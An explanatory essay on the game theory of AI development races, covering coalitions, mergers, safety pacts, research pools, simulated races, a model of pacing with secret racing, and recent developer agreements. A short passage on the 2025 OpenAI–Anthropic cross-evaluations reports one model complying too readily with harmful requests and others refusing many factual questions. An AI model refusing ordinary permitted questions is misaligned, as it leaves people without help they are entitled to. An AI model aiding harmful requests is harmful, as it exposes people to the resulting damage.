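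In Tsoy's analysis, the firms that use the model tend to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals. Competition promotes safety here because each firm pays for its own accidents. This result doesn't carry over to an AI race, because Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks, where one firm's mistake harms everyone. The provider's problem also applies to a cloud company that has to pay for inspections while its customers and the public receive most of the benefit. In Tsoy's analysis, a legal minimum level of safety increases investment, but a very strict one could lower profits so much that the provider leaves the market.

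A cloud company with its own AI laboratory would also have mixed motives. If Google withheld computing power from Anthropic because of a dangerous training run, it would be holding back a competitor to Gemini. Anthropic could reasonably doubt Google's motive, since Google would benefit from finding its rival's work more dangerous than its own.

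## Which alliances would developers choose to form?

A supplier can impose terms on its customers, but most alliances need every member's consent. Developers may therefore never form the alliance that would most improve safety, and they may choose one that makes the race more dangerous.

A coalition structure is a complete list of who is allied with whom. Three developers have five possible structures, since they can all stay separate, all join together, or form one of three pairs and leave the third developer out. An alliance usually affects outsiders too. Each developer would rather let the others ally if outsiders gain from it, but wants to join if outsiders lose.

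d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues (1983), in *On the stability of collusive price leadership*, defined a stable coalition while studying cartels. In their model, some firms set a price together and the rest sell as much as they like at that price. A cartel is internally stable if no member would earn more by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider would earn more by joining. A firm that considers moving takes into account that the cartel will then choose a different price.

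Outsiders always earn more than members in this model, because they benefit from the high price without limiting their sales. But some cartel is always stable when the number of firms is finite. In one example, the only stable cartel has three members, no matter how many other firms there are. With five firms, each of the three members earns a profit of 0.137. A member that left would earn 0.136, because the remaining two would set a lower price. An outsider earns 0.151 and would earn only 0.149 after joining. A cartel of all five would earn each firm 0.167, but any of them could then earn 0.177 by leaving.

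### Mergers that benefit the outsider

Salant, Switzer and Reynolds (1983), in *Losses From Horizontal Merger*, found that a merger can reduce the joint profits of the firms that merge. Suppose three firms have no costs and the price is 1 minus their total output. Each sells 0.25 and earns 0.0625, so any two earn 0.125 together. If two of them merge, the market has two equal firms, which each sell 0.333 and earn 0.111. The merging firms earn less than they did separately, while the outsider's profit rises from 0.0625 to 0.111.

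When two of three firms merge, the merged firm sells less than the two did separately, which raises the price, and the third firm responds by selling more. A merger of all three would be profitable because no outside firm would be left to increase its sales. With ten firms in the same market, a merger has to include at least nine of them to be profitable.

A merger in the Armstrong race helps the partners slightly and the outsider much more. Suppose there are three teams with μ = 1, an enmity of 1 and no knowledge of capabilities. Each team's payoff is its chance of winning safely, which is 0.111. If two teams merge and the new team is no stronger than the others, it gets 0.25, or 0.125 for each partner. The outsider also gets 0.25. Each partner therefore gains 0.014, while the outsider gains 0.139, ten times as much, without negotiating or giving up control of its company.

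All three developers might therefore agree that two of them should merge, while each waits for the other two to do it. D'Aspremont and colleagues quote the economist George Stigler, who wrote that a merger's promoter gets "almost every encouragement, in fact, except participation". A merger that also saves money or combines useful skills would be more attractive to the partners.

### Agreements that help outsiders

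Environmental treaties raise the same problem on a larger scale. When some countries cut pollution, others get cleaner air without cutting their own. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, studied treaties that no outside authority can enforce and concluded that they achieve little when many countries share the resource. Carraro and Siniscalco, in *Strategies for the International Protection of the Environment*, found that stable coalitions exist but that few countries join them.

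The same reasoning applies to safety research that everyone can use. Suppose each of five developers gains 1 from every unit of safety research that anyone does, and that doing q units costs a developer q²/2. A developer on its own does one unit. In a coalition of k developers, each member counts the benefit to all k, so each does k units.

| Members | Total research | Each member's payoff | Each outsider's payoff |
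|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | – | 4.5 |
| 2 | 7 | 5.0 | 6.5 |
| 3 | 11 | 6.5 | 10.5 |
| 4 | 17 | 9.0 | 16.5 |
| 5 | 25 | 12.5 | – |

With five developers, the largest stable coalition has three members. A fourth developer's payoff would fall from 10.5 to 9 if it joined. The three achieve 30% of the increase in research that all five could achieve together. With ten developers, the largest stable coalition still has three members but achieves only 7% of the possible increase.

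Fewer than ten companies develop the most advanced AI, so there is more hope for cooperation among them than among countries negotiating over the climate. *International environmental agreements reconsidered*, a chapter published by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, concludes that cooperation among a few countries can bring large benefits, though it may still fail. It cites the four-member North Pacific Fur Seal Treaty as a success.

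Members can also pay outsiders to join. In the example, a fourth member would raise the payoff of the original three from 6.5 to 9 each. The newcomer would lose 1.5 by joining, which the three could cover by paying 0.5 each and still be better off. But each of the three could then do better by leaving. The journal version of Carraro and Siniscalco's paper, reprinted in the collection *Coalitions and Networks*, likewise concludes that payments can enlarge a coalition, even to include everyone, but only with some form of commitment.

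### What happens when a member leaves a safety pact?

The size of a stable coalition depends heavily on what the remaining members do after one leaves. *Co-operation vs. Free Riding in International Environmental Affairs* (Tulkens, 1997) contrasts the pessimistic view of Barrett and of Carraro and Siniscalco with a more optimistic one from cooperative game theory, in which a coalition of every country can be stable. If one departure ended all cooperation, a developer in the five-member research coalition would stay, because it would get 12.5 by staying and 4.5 by leaving.

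In a safety pact, developers limit the risks they take instead of paying for research. An outsider can then exploit the members' caution to win the race. The table shows how this affects payoffs in the Armstrong race with three teams.

| Pact | Each member's payoff | Outsider's payoff | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.111 | 67% |
| Two members, always fully safe | 0.185 | 0.437 | 19% |
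| Two members, free to lower their safety level | 0.156 | 0.200 | 49% |
| All three | 0.333 | – | 0% |

If the members of a pact promise full safety whatever anyone else does, a pact of all three teams is unstable, because a team that leaves raises its payoff from 0.333 to 0.437. A pact of two is stable, and the third team stays out.

Now suppose that when one team leaves a three-member pact, the two remaining members choose the common safety level that is best for them. With an outsider in the race, they lower it from 1 to about 0.56. The team that left then gets only 0.2, so the three-member pact is stable. By this calculation, which is not in the original paper, a pact of all the teams is stable with up to six teams. With seven, a team gains slightly by leaving, since it gets 0.145 instead of 0.143.

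If members promise to stay cautious even when others leave, they limit the damage from a shrinking pact but make leaving more attractive. A pact that lets members race once anyone leaves is more likely to include everyone, but it is more dangerous if it fails. These tradeoffs assume that teams leave openly. If a team stayed in the pact and cheated secretly, the other members would not respond until someone noticed.

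An alliance's stability also depends on its membership rules. In *Membership Rules and Stability of Coalition Structures in Positive Externality Games*, Finus and Rundshagen (2009) compared six sets of rules for coalitions that benefit outsiders. Agreements were easier to sustain when members could refuse newcomers and when forming a coalition required more players to consent. This makes the windfall clause of Bova and colleagues look more promising. The clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so a developer can't refuse to sign and still benefit from the others' promises.

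Developers might not believe such a rule. In the research example, if one of five developers refuses to join, the other four get 9 each if they go ahead without it and 4.5 each if they give up. They would be strongly tempted to go ahead, and a developer that expects this can safely refuse. *Stable Coalitions* compares many versions of the rules, and the stable size ranges from a few members to full membership.

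### Pools that hurt outsiders

A research pool that makes its members more competitive puts outsiders at a disadvantage. Bloch (1995), in *Endogenous Structures of Association in Oligopolies*, studied firms that form associations to cut their costs and then compete for customers. He found that the associations were unequal in size and inefficient.

Suppose five firms sell the same product at a price of 30 minus their total output. Each firm's cost per unit is 10 minus the number of firms in its pool, including itself, so each new partner lowers that cost by 1. The table shows profits under the main ways of dividing the firms into pools.

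| Pools | Each member of the largest pool | Each firm outside it |
|---|---|---|
| All separate | – | 12.3 |
| Two together, three alone | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Three together, two alone | 20.3 | 6.3 |
| Three together, the other two together | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Four together, one alone | 20.3 | 2.3 |
| All five together | 17.4 | – |

Firms outside the pool do worse as it grows, so they want to join, but the members don't want all of them. If three firms form a pool and close it, the other two form their own, which lowers the profit of each of the three to 17.4. Four firms can do better, because the fifth has nobody left to ally with. The four won't admit the fifth, because each member's unit cost would fall only from 6 to 5, while the newcomer's would fall from 9 to 5, making it a much stronger competitor.

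Yi's *Endogenous formation of joint ventures with efficiency gains* extends Bloch's analysis and reports Bloch's general result for this kind of market. With N firms, the larger pool has about (3N + 1)/4 members, and the others form a second pool. But if any firm may join a pool, the only stable outcome is a single pool of all the firms, which is also best for customers.

Charging an entry fee sometimes solves the problem. In the example, the fifth firm would gain 15.1 by joining and the other four would lose a total of 11.6, so a fee between those amounts could leave all five better off. Yi shows that in other cases no fee works, because cutting everyone's costs lowers the price so much that the industry's total profit falls.

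The size of the pool also depends on how much each additional partner saves. In some of Yi's examples, each new partner brings a bigger saving than the last, and the large pool includes more of the industry, sometimes all of it. In another example, each new partner brings a smaller saving than the last. One firm is then left out in an industry of three to seven firms, and an industry of eight to 36 firms splits into three pools. Differences between firms can also divide an industry. Belleflamme found that the prediction of a single open pool depends on the firms being identical, and that unequal firms may split into two associations even when anyone can join.

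A government can press rivals to combine. Yi describes three groups that were competing in the early 1990s to set the American standard for high-definition television. They joined forces in 1993 at the strong urging of the Federal Communications Commission, which expected the combined system to be better and to arrive sooner.

### Which research would AI developers pool?

These results suggest that capability pools would be easier to start than safety pacts, and that pool members would want to exclude some rivals. In Gan's race, for example, the outsider becomes less likely to win when the other two developers pool their capability findings.

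Unlike Bloch's firms, the members share a risk of catastrophe, which gives them a reason to admit the outsider. If there is no catastrophe, excluding the outsider raises each member's expected reward by only about 4%. Admitting it and sharing everything lowers the risk of catastrophe to 6%. After accounting for the longer wait, Gan's formulas imply that the members would prefer to exclude the outsider only if they could keep the risk below roughly 20% while it was still racing. That looks unlikely under his main assumptions. Developers who thought the danger was much smaller, or who doubted that the newcomer would share its best findings, could easily decide to exclude it.

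Pools for safety research are more like environmental treaties if the findings spread easily. *Endogenous Formation of Research Coalitions with Spillovers* finds that a coalition of every firm would be best for society but rarely forms when much of the research leaks, because outsiders benefit without contributing. In that case, letting members refuse newcomers leads to larger coalitions and more research. The paper also suggests government subsidies to encourage firms to join. A developer that wants other companies in its safety pool may have to offer them something they can't get outside it, such as early access to results or help applying them.

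One agreement could cover both kinds of research by giving access to the capability pool only to developers that accept a safety pact. Developers would then lose by staying out. But they would join for the faster capability research, so the pact would have to slow them by more than the pool sped them up.

### Allies who have to share a prize

Members of a research pool can each sell their own product, but allies in a race may win something that only one of them can control. Economists model this situation as a contest, in which each player puts effort into winning a prize and can't recover that effort, win or lose. In the simplest version, a player's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort.

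Suppose three equal players compete for a prize worth 1. Each spends 0.222, wins a third of the time and so earns 0.111 on average. If two of them form an alliance, their gain depends on how they choose their effort and what happens if they win.

| What the two allies do | Each ally's payoff | Outsider's payoff | Total effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay separate | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.67 |
| Act as one and split the prize | 0.125 | 0.250 | 0.50 |
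| Choose their own effort and split the prize | 0.111 | 0.444 | 0.33 |
| Choose their own effort and then fight over the prize | 0.030 | 0.640 | 0.30 |

Allies that choose their own effort are tempted to free-ride, leaving the work to their partner. In this example, free-riding cancels the whole benefit of the alliance. The allies do much worse if they must later fight each other over the prize. Each would put 0.25 of effort into that fight and win half the time, so beating the outsider is worth only 0.25 to each ally. They therefore put in 0.02 each against the outsider's 0.16, and the alliance wins 20% of the time.

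Alliances are common in real conflicts, although simple theory implies that they shouldn't form. This is called the alliance puzzle. Esteban and Sákovics showed in 2003 that no alliance forms in a three-player contest of this kind if the prize is indivisible and one ally's effort is a perfect substitute for the other's. Konishi and Pan changed the assumption about effort in *Endogenous Alliances in Survival Contests* (2021). In their model, alliances competed with each other when allies' efforts were moderately complementary, meaning that each ally's effort made the other's more useful. No meaningful alliance formed when efforts were too easily substituted or too complementary.

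One developer might have plenty of computers while another has better researchers, so an alliance could make both more effective. Suppose it doubles what each unit of their effort achieves. Two allies that act as one and split the prize then earn 0.222 each, twice what they would earn alone, and the outsider earns 0.111, the same as with no alliance. If the allies' effort becomes more than twice as effective, the alliance hurts the outsider. But allies that choose their effort separately and expect to fight over the prize earn only 0.056 each, even when their effort is twice as effective. An agreement on dividing the prize could therefore matter more to them than better technology.

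*Alliances and Technological Partnerships in Contests* (2026) treats alliances, whose members share a prize, as separate from technological partnerships, which lower the cost of effort. Technological partnerships can help keep all players in one alliance, but when free-riding is extreme, players must also be able to block alliance changes that involve their technological partners. A developer might have this power if its partner needed its computers to train models.

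### Who allies with whom?

Skaperdas (1998), in *On the Formation of Alliances in Conflict and Contests*, considered three players whose strengths are fixed, so none can free-ride. Two of them form an alliance only if combining their strength has increasing returns, meaning it improves their odds more than proportionally. In that case, the two weaker players tend to ally against the strongest.

For example, suppose the three players have strengths of 3, 2 and 2, and each side's chance of winning is proportional to the square of its strength. Without an alliance, the strong player wins 53% of the time and each weak one 24%. If the weak players combine, they win 64% of the time, or 32% each after they settle who gets the prize. The weak players therefore choose each other, since one that joined the strong player would win the prize only 27% of the time, because its partner would probably beat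 it in the end.

Among AI developers, this would mean that the followers join forces against the leader, which would make the race more dangerous if they became a close second. But the Armstrong race with known capabilities gives a different prediction. In the earlier example, with capabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 and an enmity of 1, the leader's expected payoff is 0.3 and the other two get nothing. If the bottom two merge and reach 0.85, they still lose and get nothing. If the top two merge and reach 1.1, their joint payoff rises to 0.6, so they gain from a merger that also lowers the risk.

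The predictions differ because a follower in Skaperdas's model always has some chance of winning, which rises with its strength, whereas a follower in this version of the Armstrong race has no chance unless it becomes the leader. Real developers know roughly how they compare with their rivals but could be wrong, so followers may well think that combining would help them. A leading developer may not want to share control with its closest rival, even if it would gain from the merger.

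### Do two blocs race harder than many developers?

If alliances keep forming, the race may end up as a contest between two blocs. In the simple contest, this reduces total effort because a bloc's members no longer put effort into beating each other. Three separate players exert a total effort of 0.67, but only 0.5 if two of them act as one against the third. Four separate players exert 0.75, which also falls to 0.5 if they form two pairs.

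Pooling can still make research faster, even though it doesn't raise effort. If working together makes each pair's effort more than one and a half times as effective, the two blocs make faster progress than the four separate developers did. Whether that is more dangerous depends on whether safety work speeds up too.

Hostility between the blocs can also offset the reduction in risk from having fewer competitors. In the Armstrong race without knowledge of capabilities, the risk depends on the number of teams multiplied by the enmity between them. With μ = 1, the risk of disaster is 50% both for four teams with an enmity of 0.5 and for two blocs with an enmity of 1. If two companies would each be content for the other to win, but two governments would each see the other's victory as a calamity, dividing the industry between the governments could make the race more dangerous.

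### Alliances in the laboratory

In *Brothers in Arms*, Ke, Konrad and Morath (2013) had participants compete in contests where two allies faced an outsider. The allies free-rode much less than the alliance puzzle implies, even though they could not talk to each other and did not play together repeatedly. But their solidarity quickly weakened or disappeared once they had beaten the outsider and had to compete with each other for the prize.

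Herbst, Konrad and Morath (2015), in *Endogenous Group Formation in Experimental Contests*, let some of the players choose whether to join an alliance. Players who had chosen their alliance coped better with free-riding than those the experimenters had assigned to one. Players inclined to spend more effort than average preferred to compete alone. When the experimenters made them join an alliance, they spent even more effort and their partners spent less.

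An alliance of AI developers might therefore work better than the contest formulas suggest, at least until victory is close. The most determined racers may also be the least willing to join. But the participants in the laboratory experiments were individuals spending small sums, and their effort endangered nobody. A company has contracts, shareholders and staff who can leave, and any of these could make its alliances stronger or weaker than those in the experiments.

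### Blocs in a simulated AI race

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game about an AI race, in which four teams usually represent the United States, China and a large technology company from each country. The teams choose policies and research projects, some of them in secret, and a facilitator decides what happens, partly by rolling dice. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) summarises what three facilitators saw in 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024.

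In the games, blocs typically formed along national lines. The Chinese government and the Chinese company often acted as a single player, and their teams spent most turns planning at the same table, although nobody had told them to. American companies usually sided with their government, but they wanted favours in return and acted behind its back more often than the Chinese company did with its own. Joint bodies for safety research or capability research tended to appear midway through a game, and nationalisation or public-private partnerships near the end.

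In quite a few games, the bloc that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing, a move that the contest models leave out. The facilitators came to think that a good result often required agreements protecting each state's independence, whoever won. In the Armstrong race, such an agreement would lower the enmity between blocs without changing the number of blocs.

Teams agreed to slow down or to develop the most powerful AI together in only a few games, and they often broke those agreements. Often more than one team finished on the final turn. Each then rolled separately for the safety of its system, and one unsafe system was enough for the story to end badly. No team delayed its final release because of immediate safety concerns, although the facilitators offered this option in almost every game. Pausing before reaching the most advanced systems frequently led to better results.

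The evidence consists of impressions from three facilitators, not a count of outcomes. The facilitators helped design the game, decided the results of players' actions and co-wrote the paper. They had written records for only 17 of the 43 games. Most players were Europeans or Americans with an interest in AI, so their ideas about how the Chinese government would act may be a poor guide to what it would do. The rules also started the race with two countries and a company from each, which made national blocs an obvious choice. A game in which Amazon owned shares in two competing developers and SpaceX rented its computers to a rival might have produced quite different alliances.

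## Can rivals agree to slow down and keep the agreement?

A safety pact that no developer would openly leave can still fail if members stay and cheat. Without an outside enforcer, a pact lasts only if each developer expects to lose more than it gains by cheating.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, asked when two profit-seeking firms could keep to a safe pace without government intervention. In their earlier model, a firm that stopped could never restart. In the new model, firms can speed up, slow down or pause at any time, and each can see the other's progress, so a firm can stay careful for as long as its rival does.

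### A race against a rising threshold

At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). A firm's capability is its total progress so far. The safety threshold is the level of capability that safety research and institutions can currently handle, and it rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1.

There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, both firms face a hazard λ of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The danger depends only on the leader's position, so a follower can't reduce it by slowing down. Pausing doesn't remove the danger immediately either, because the leader's existing system stays above the threshold until safety catches up.

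A firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at a smaller rate β. If both race, their profits grow at α − β. If both pace, which here means advancing along the threshold at speed g, their profits grow at g(α − β). With a discount rate of r, and in units of a firm's current yearly profit, pacing forever is worth

P = 1/[r − g(α − β)],

and racing forever from the threshold is worth

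R = 1/[r − (α − β) + λ].

The second formula assumes the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a hazard that rises with distance. In that case they use an effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would give racing the same value.

For example, let α = 2, β = 1.9, g = 0.5 and r = 0.15, with time in years. A firm that races for a year while its rival stands still multiplies its profit by about seven. Their profits grow by only 10% a year if both race, because most of this gain cancels out, and by 5% if both pace. With a hazard of 10% a year, pacing is worth 10 and racing is worth 6.7.

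### When pacing can last

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when λ is at least (1 − g)(α − β), which is 5% a year in the example. Below this cutoff, permanent pacing is impossible. No rival can go faster than a firm that is racing, so a firm that races forever gets at least R whatever its rival does. It would therefore never accept the lower value of pacing.

Above the cutoff, the firms can sustain pacing by threatening to race forever if either speeds up. But racing can also last, because a firm that expects its rival to race may gain nothing by slowing down.

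Racing stops being an equilibrium when the hazard λ is above (1 − g)α. To see why, suppose a firm is exactly at the threshold, slightly ahead of a rival that always races. By pacing for a moment instead of racing, the leader gives up profit growth of (1 − g)α and avoids the hazard λ, so it prefers to pace briefly if λ is larger, even though its rival won't. In the example, this second cutoff is a hazard rate of 100% a year, which means a 63% chance of disaster within a year.

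| Effective hazard | In the example | What can last |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 5% a year | Racing only |
| Between the two cutoffs | 5% to 100% a year | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 100% a year | Pacing, but not racing by both firms from every position |

The middle region is very wide here because the firms take so much business from each other. Every firm in it would prefer pacing, but none can bring it about by slowing down alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader slows down until its rival catches up, and then both race. The leader earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced throughout. If its rival had been willing to pace after catching up, the same slowdown would have led to permanent safety.

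Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs when the hazard is constant. With g = 0.75, they fall to 2.5% and 50%. More productive safety research led developers to speed up in Gan's race, but in this model it makes pacing easier to sustain, because a firm that keeps to the threshold gives up less growth.

The firms also have to start close enough to the threshold. With a hazard of 10% a year, two level firms in the example would wait for safety to catch up only if this took less than about three years and three months, and would otherwise keep racing.

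Firms also don't always prefer safe pacing to other agreements. Fudenberg and Koh show that in part of the middle region, which includes this example, both firms can earn more by taking turns moving ahead of the threshold. Two developers might therefore keep their agreement and still run a risk that the public would not have accepted.

All this assumes that the firms agree on the size of the hazard and the speed of safety research, but real developers disagree about both. In the example, a developer that estimates the hazard at 3% a year would race, even against a rival that estimates it at 10% and would like to pace.

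### Hidden models and late discoveries

AI developers use new models internally before they release them. To represent this, Fudenberg and Koh added a lag L between developing a capability and deploying it, and the rival sees the capability only when it is deployed. A firm can then race in secret for time L. By the time its rival finds out, the firm has built a lead of L(1 − g), which it keeps even if the rival races from then on.

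In the middle region, pacing can last only if the lag is no longer than a critical value, L*. This is the lag at which secret racing is worth exactly as much as pacing. Putting the numbers from the example into their formulas gives these limits:

| Hazard when racing | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| 5% a year | None |
| 10% a year | 5 months |
| 20% a year | 13 months |
| 30% a year | 19 months |
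| 50% a year | 32 months |
| 100% a year or more | Any |

The limits depend heavily on the assumed profits, so five months is not a reliable estimate for the real industry. The model is still useful for showing that the smaller the danger seems, the sooner developers need to discover cheating.

When a developer postpones releases for safety but continues its research, the lag grows. Its rivals then know less about its progress and may suspect that it is racing. Fudenberg and Koh suggest embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a developer and follow its unreleased models. They could shorten or remove the lag. Evaluators would make pacing possible in more cases but wouldn't guarantee it, because racing remains an equilibrium for every lag in the middle region.

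### Why information is dangerous in one model and helpful in another

This does not necessarily contradict the Armstrong race, in which developers take more risks when they know more about each other, because the two models deal with different kinds of information.

In the Armstrong race, a team learns its rival's fixed capability and then chooses its safety level once. A follower knows how much safety it must give up to overtake, and the leader knows how much it must give up to stay ahead, but neither can respond to what the other does. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can see whether a rival is keeping to the agreed pace and can punish it if it isn't.

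We can add this second kind of information to the Armstrong race. Suppose two teams, with μ = 1 and an enmity of 1, promise each other full safety, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. Each has an expected payoff of 0.5. A team that secretly lowers its safety level to 0.82 wins two thirds of the time and raises its expected payoff to 0.544. But if the other team notices in time, both return to the racing equilibrium, where each gets 0.25. A 15% chance of being noticed is enough to make cheating worse than keeping the promise.

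An inspector who can tell whether a developer is cheating will usually also learn how advanced its models are. If the inspector passes everything on to rivals, a follower may discover that it is close enough to the leader to gamble on overtaking it. A pact could reduce this risk by having inspectors report only whether each developer is within the agreed limit. The report would still reveal a little about capability, and rivals would have to trust the inspector's judgement without seeing the evidence.

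### When only some developers slow down

Fudenberg and Koh model only two firms, so a pact between them leaves nobody out. We can use Gan's race to study a pact that leaves some developers out. Suppose m of the N developers form a pact and choose one research share together to maximise their joint payoff. All N start level, and the members consider arriving a month sooner.

1. The members produce m/N of the total hazard, so the extra hazard costs them mV/N, where V is the value of a month of delay by everyone.
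2. They get their rewards sooner, which is worth the discount rate r.
3. They can't take the prize from one another, only from the N − m outsiders. Their better odds are worth κπ(N − m)/N, where κ measures how much a head start counts and π is the prize's share of everything at stake.

Setting the cost equal to the gains and multiplying by N/m gives the members' hurdle:

V = Nr/m + κπ(N − m)/m.

With three developers and Gan's values, the hurdle is 8.25% a month for a developer on its own, 2.25% for a pact of two (the same as for the two-member research pool) and 0.25% for a pact of all three. The hurdle falls most when the second member joins, partly because the two stop competing with each other and partly because they count two thirds of the hazard instead of one third.

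The 2.25% figure holds only while all three developers have the same research share. Once the members slow down, their chance of winning falls and the outsider's rises, which changes everyone's incentives. The two-member row below accounts for this by interpolating between Gan's published outcomes, and the other rows are his own figures.

| Who slows down | Their research share | Research share of the others | Risk of catastrophe |
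|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 50% | 75% |
| One developer | 0.06% | 35% | 57% |
| Two, at the pace that is best for them | about 3.4% | about 24% | about 47% |
| All three | 0.06% | – | 6% |

The developer that slows down alone achieves 27% of the risk reduction that the same rule would bring if it bound everyone. It would win the prize only about 1% of the time, and its expected payoff would fall by about a fifth. A developer that makes a smaller sacrifice, by limiting only its own research share to 5%, achieves a similar fraction (28%) of the risk reduction from a common 5% rule.

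Gan finds that when one of three developers slows down slightly, the other two slow down a little if the prize is worth more than three times a developer's ordinary business, and speed up if it is worth less. In his main example, the prize is worth exactly three times as much. A developer that slows down to set an example therefore can't be sure that the others will slow down at all.

A pact of two achieves about 41% of the possible reduction. The outsider also slows down, because it now wins 58% of the time and has more to lose in a catastrophe. Its expected payoff is almost three times what it would be with no pact. It would still do about 15% better by joining, so in this calculation no member of a three-way pact gains by openly leaving.

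Secret cheating is a much bigger problem than leaving openly, because a developer that leaves openly loses by it. If two members keep to 0.06% until the end and the third secretly uses about 4%, the cheater's expected payoff rises by about 70% and the risk rises from 6% to just under 20%.

### What developers have promised

Developers have made several safety promises to one another or to the public. Few of these promises limit the speed of development, and rivals can do very little to check whether they are kept.

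| Promise or agreement | What holds developers to it | What others can check | Does it cover speed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's promise to help a rival, 2018 | OpenAI's own word | Whether OpenAI is still competing, but not whether the conditions for helping are met | Yes, one competitor would drop out |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's joint evaluations, 2025 | Nothing after the exercise ended | How released models behaved | No |
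| Cross-testing deal between the same two, 2026 | A legal contract, but they didn't complete it | How released models behave | No |
| Safety talks between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, 2026 | Nothing, because talks are not a pact | Nothing | No announced limit |
| White House Accord, 2026 | Voluntary, with no penalties | Outside auditors check safety controls | No |
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators, 2026 | Anthropic's own commitment | Practices and models inside the company | No, but they could verify a limit |
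| Anthropic's training delay and waiting period, 2026 | Anthropic's own decision | Embedded evaluators could confirm both | Yes, for one developer |

The oldest and most ambitious promise is in OpenAI's 2018 charter. OpenAI said that if a safety-conscious project with compatible values came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it. It suggested that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

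In the Armstrong race with known capabilities, this could be very valuable, because the leader would lose a close follower just when the race was most dangerous. But OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival shares its values and is close enough to success. To judge how close a rival is, it would have to know a lot about the rival's unreleased models. OpenAI was still competing with Anthropic and Google in late 2026.

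### Testing each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran some of their own safety tests on each other's models and published the results. Anthropic tested four OpenAI models, including GPT-4o and o3, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both companies relaxed some safeguards for the tests. Each company found faults in the other's models. For example, GPT-4o cooperated too readily with harmful requests, and the Claude models refused to answer many factual questions when they were unsure.

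The exercise showed that close rivals could cooperate on safety without merging or owning shares in each other. It involved models that customers could already use, so it revealed little about what either company was developing.

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic tried to make such testing a formal commitment. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported on the negotiations, and *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a summary on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, gives the proposed terms. The legally binding agreement would have given each company access to the other's commercial models but not its unreleased ones, and both would have promised not to keep the other's data. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the deal reached the contract stage before the companies dropped it.

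Even if both companies had signed, the deal would not have shortened the lag that matters in Fudenberg and Koh's model, because a developer could have passed every test on its released models while racing to build the next one. The deal might still have helped by giving each company early warning of faults that both were likely to share.

OpenAI later said it was discussing safety with more of its competitors. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported in mid-September that OpenAI was working on safety measures with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global policy chief, said the work had been going on for several weeks.

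Talks like these could help if the industry is in the middle region. Each developer would then be willing to pace if it expected the others to, and non-binding statements could change what it expects. Fudenberg and Koh note that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk all voiced support for pacing after Amodei called for it in September. If the perceived hazard is below the lower cutoff, however, these statements would not change anyone's pace.

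### The White House Accord

President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The companies were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI, Meta and the chip maker Nvidia. Gan describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that these controls work, hire an independent auditor or evaluator, and set up an independent board committee to oversee the results. The companies will also meet regularly to agree on safety standards.

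The accord has no penalties, although it says that turning the steps into law may make sense later. It also doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI.

Gan concludes that the accord won't slow the race in his model, because each developer still chooses its own research share and gains as much as before from speeding up. Turning the four layers into law wouldn't change this unless the law also limited speed. Audits could still make the race safer by leading developers to do more safety research, though in his model developers respond by speeding up capability research, which cancels part of the benefit.

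His model leaves out the accord's auditors, so it can't show how many accidents they would prevent. The auditors could also help with a later agreement on speed, because developers would already be used to letting outsiders in. But the accord doesn't require anyone to publish the audit results, and rivals can't respond to results they haven't seen.

### Anthropic slows down alone

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed three steps. First, developers would give embedded evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. He called the evaluators the key to verifying any promise about pace, and compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately.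 The second needs other companies to take part and, for legal reasons, probably the government too.

By the end of November, Anthropic had started working with embedded evaluators. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also proposed laws requiring risk assessments, testing and evaluators, and limiting how fast developers could use AI to improve AI. He still considered a complete halt "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

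Anthropic also slowed its own work. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. It did this to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve its alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

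*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives a different view of the delay's effect. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continued. Lifland thought this was a slight underestimate. The delay could still be costly to Anthropic if customers moved to a rival with a newer model, so both views may be right.

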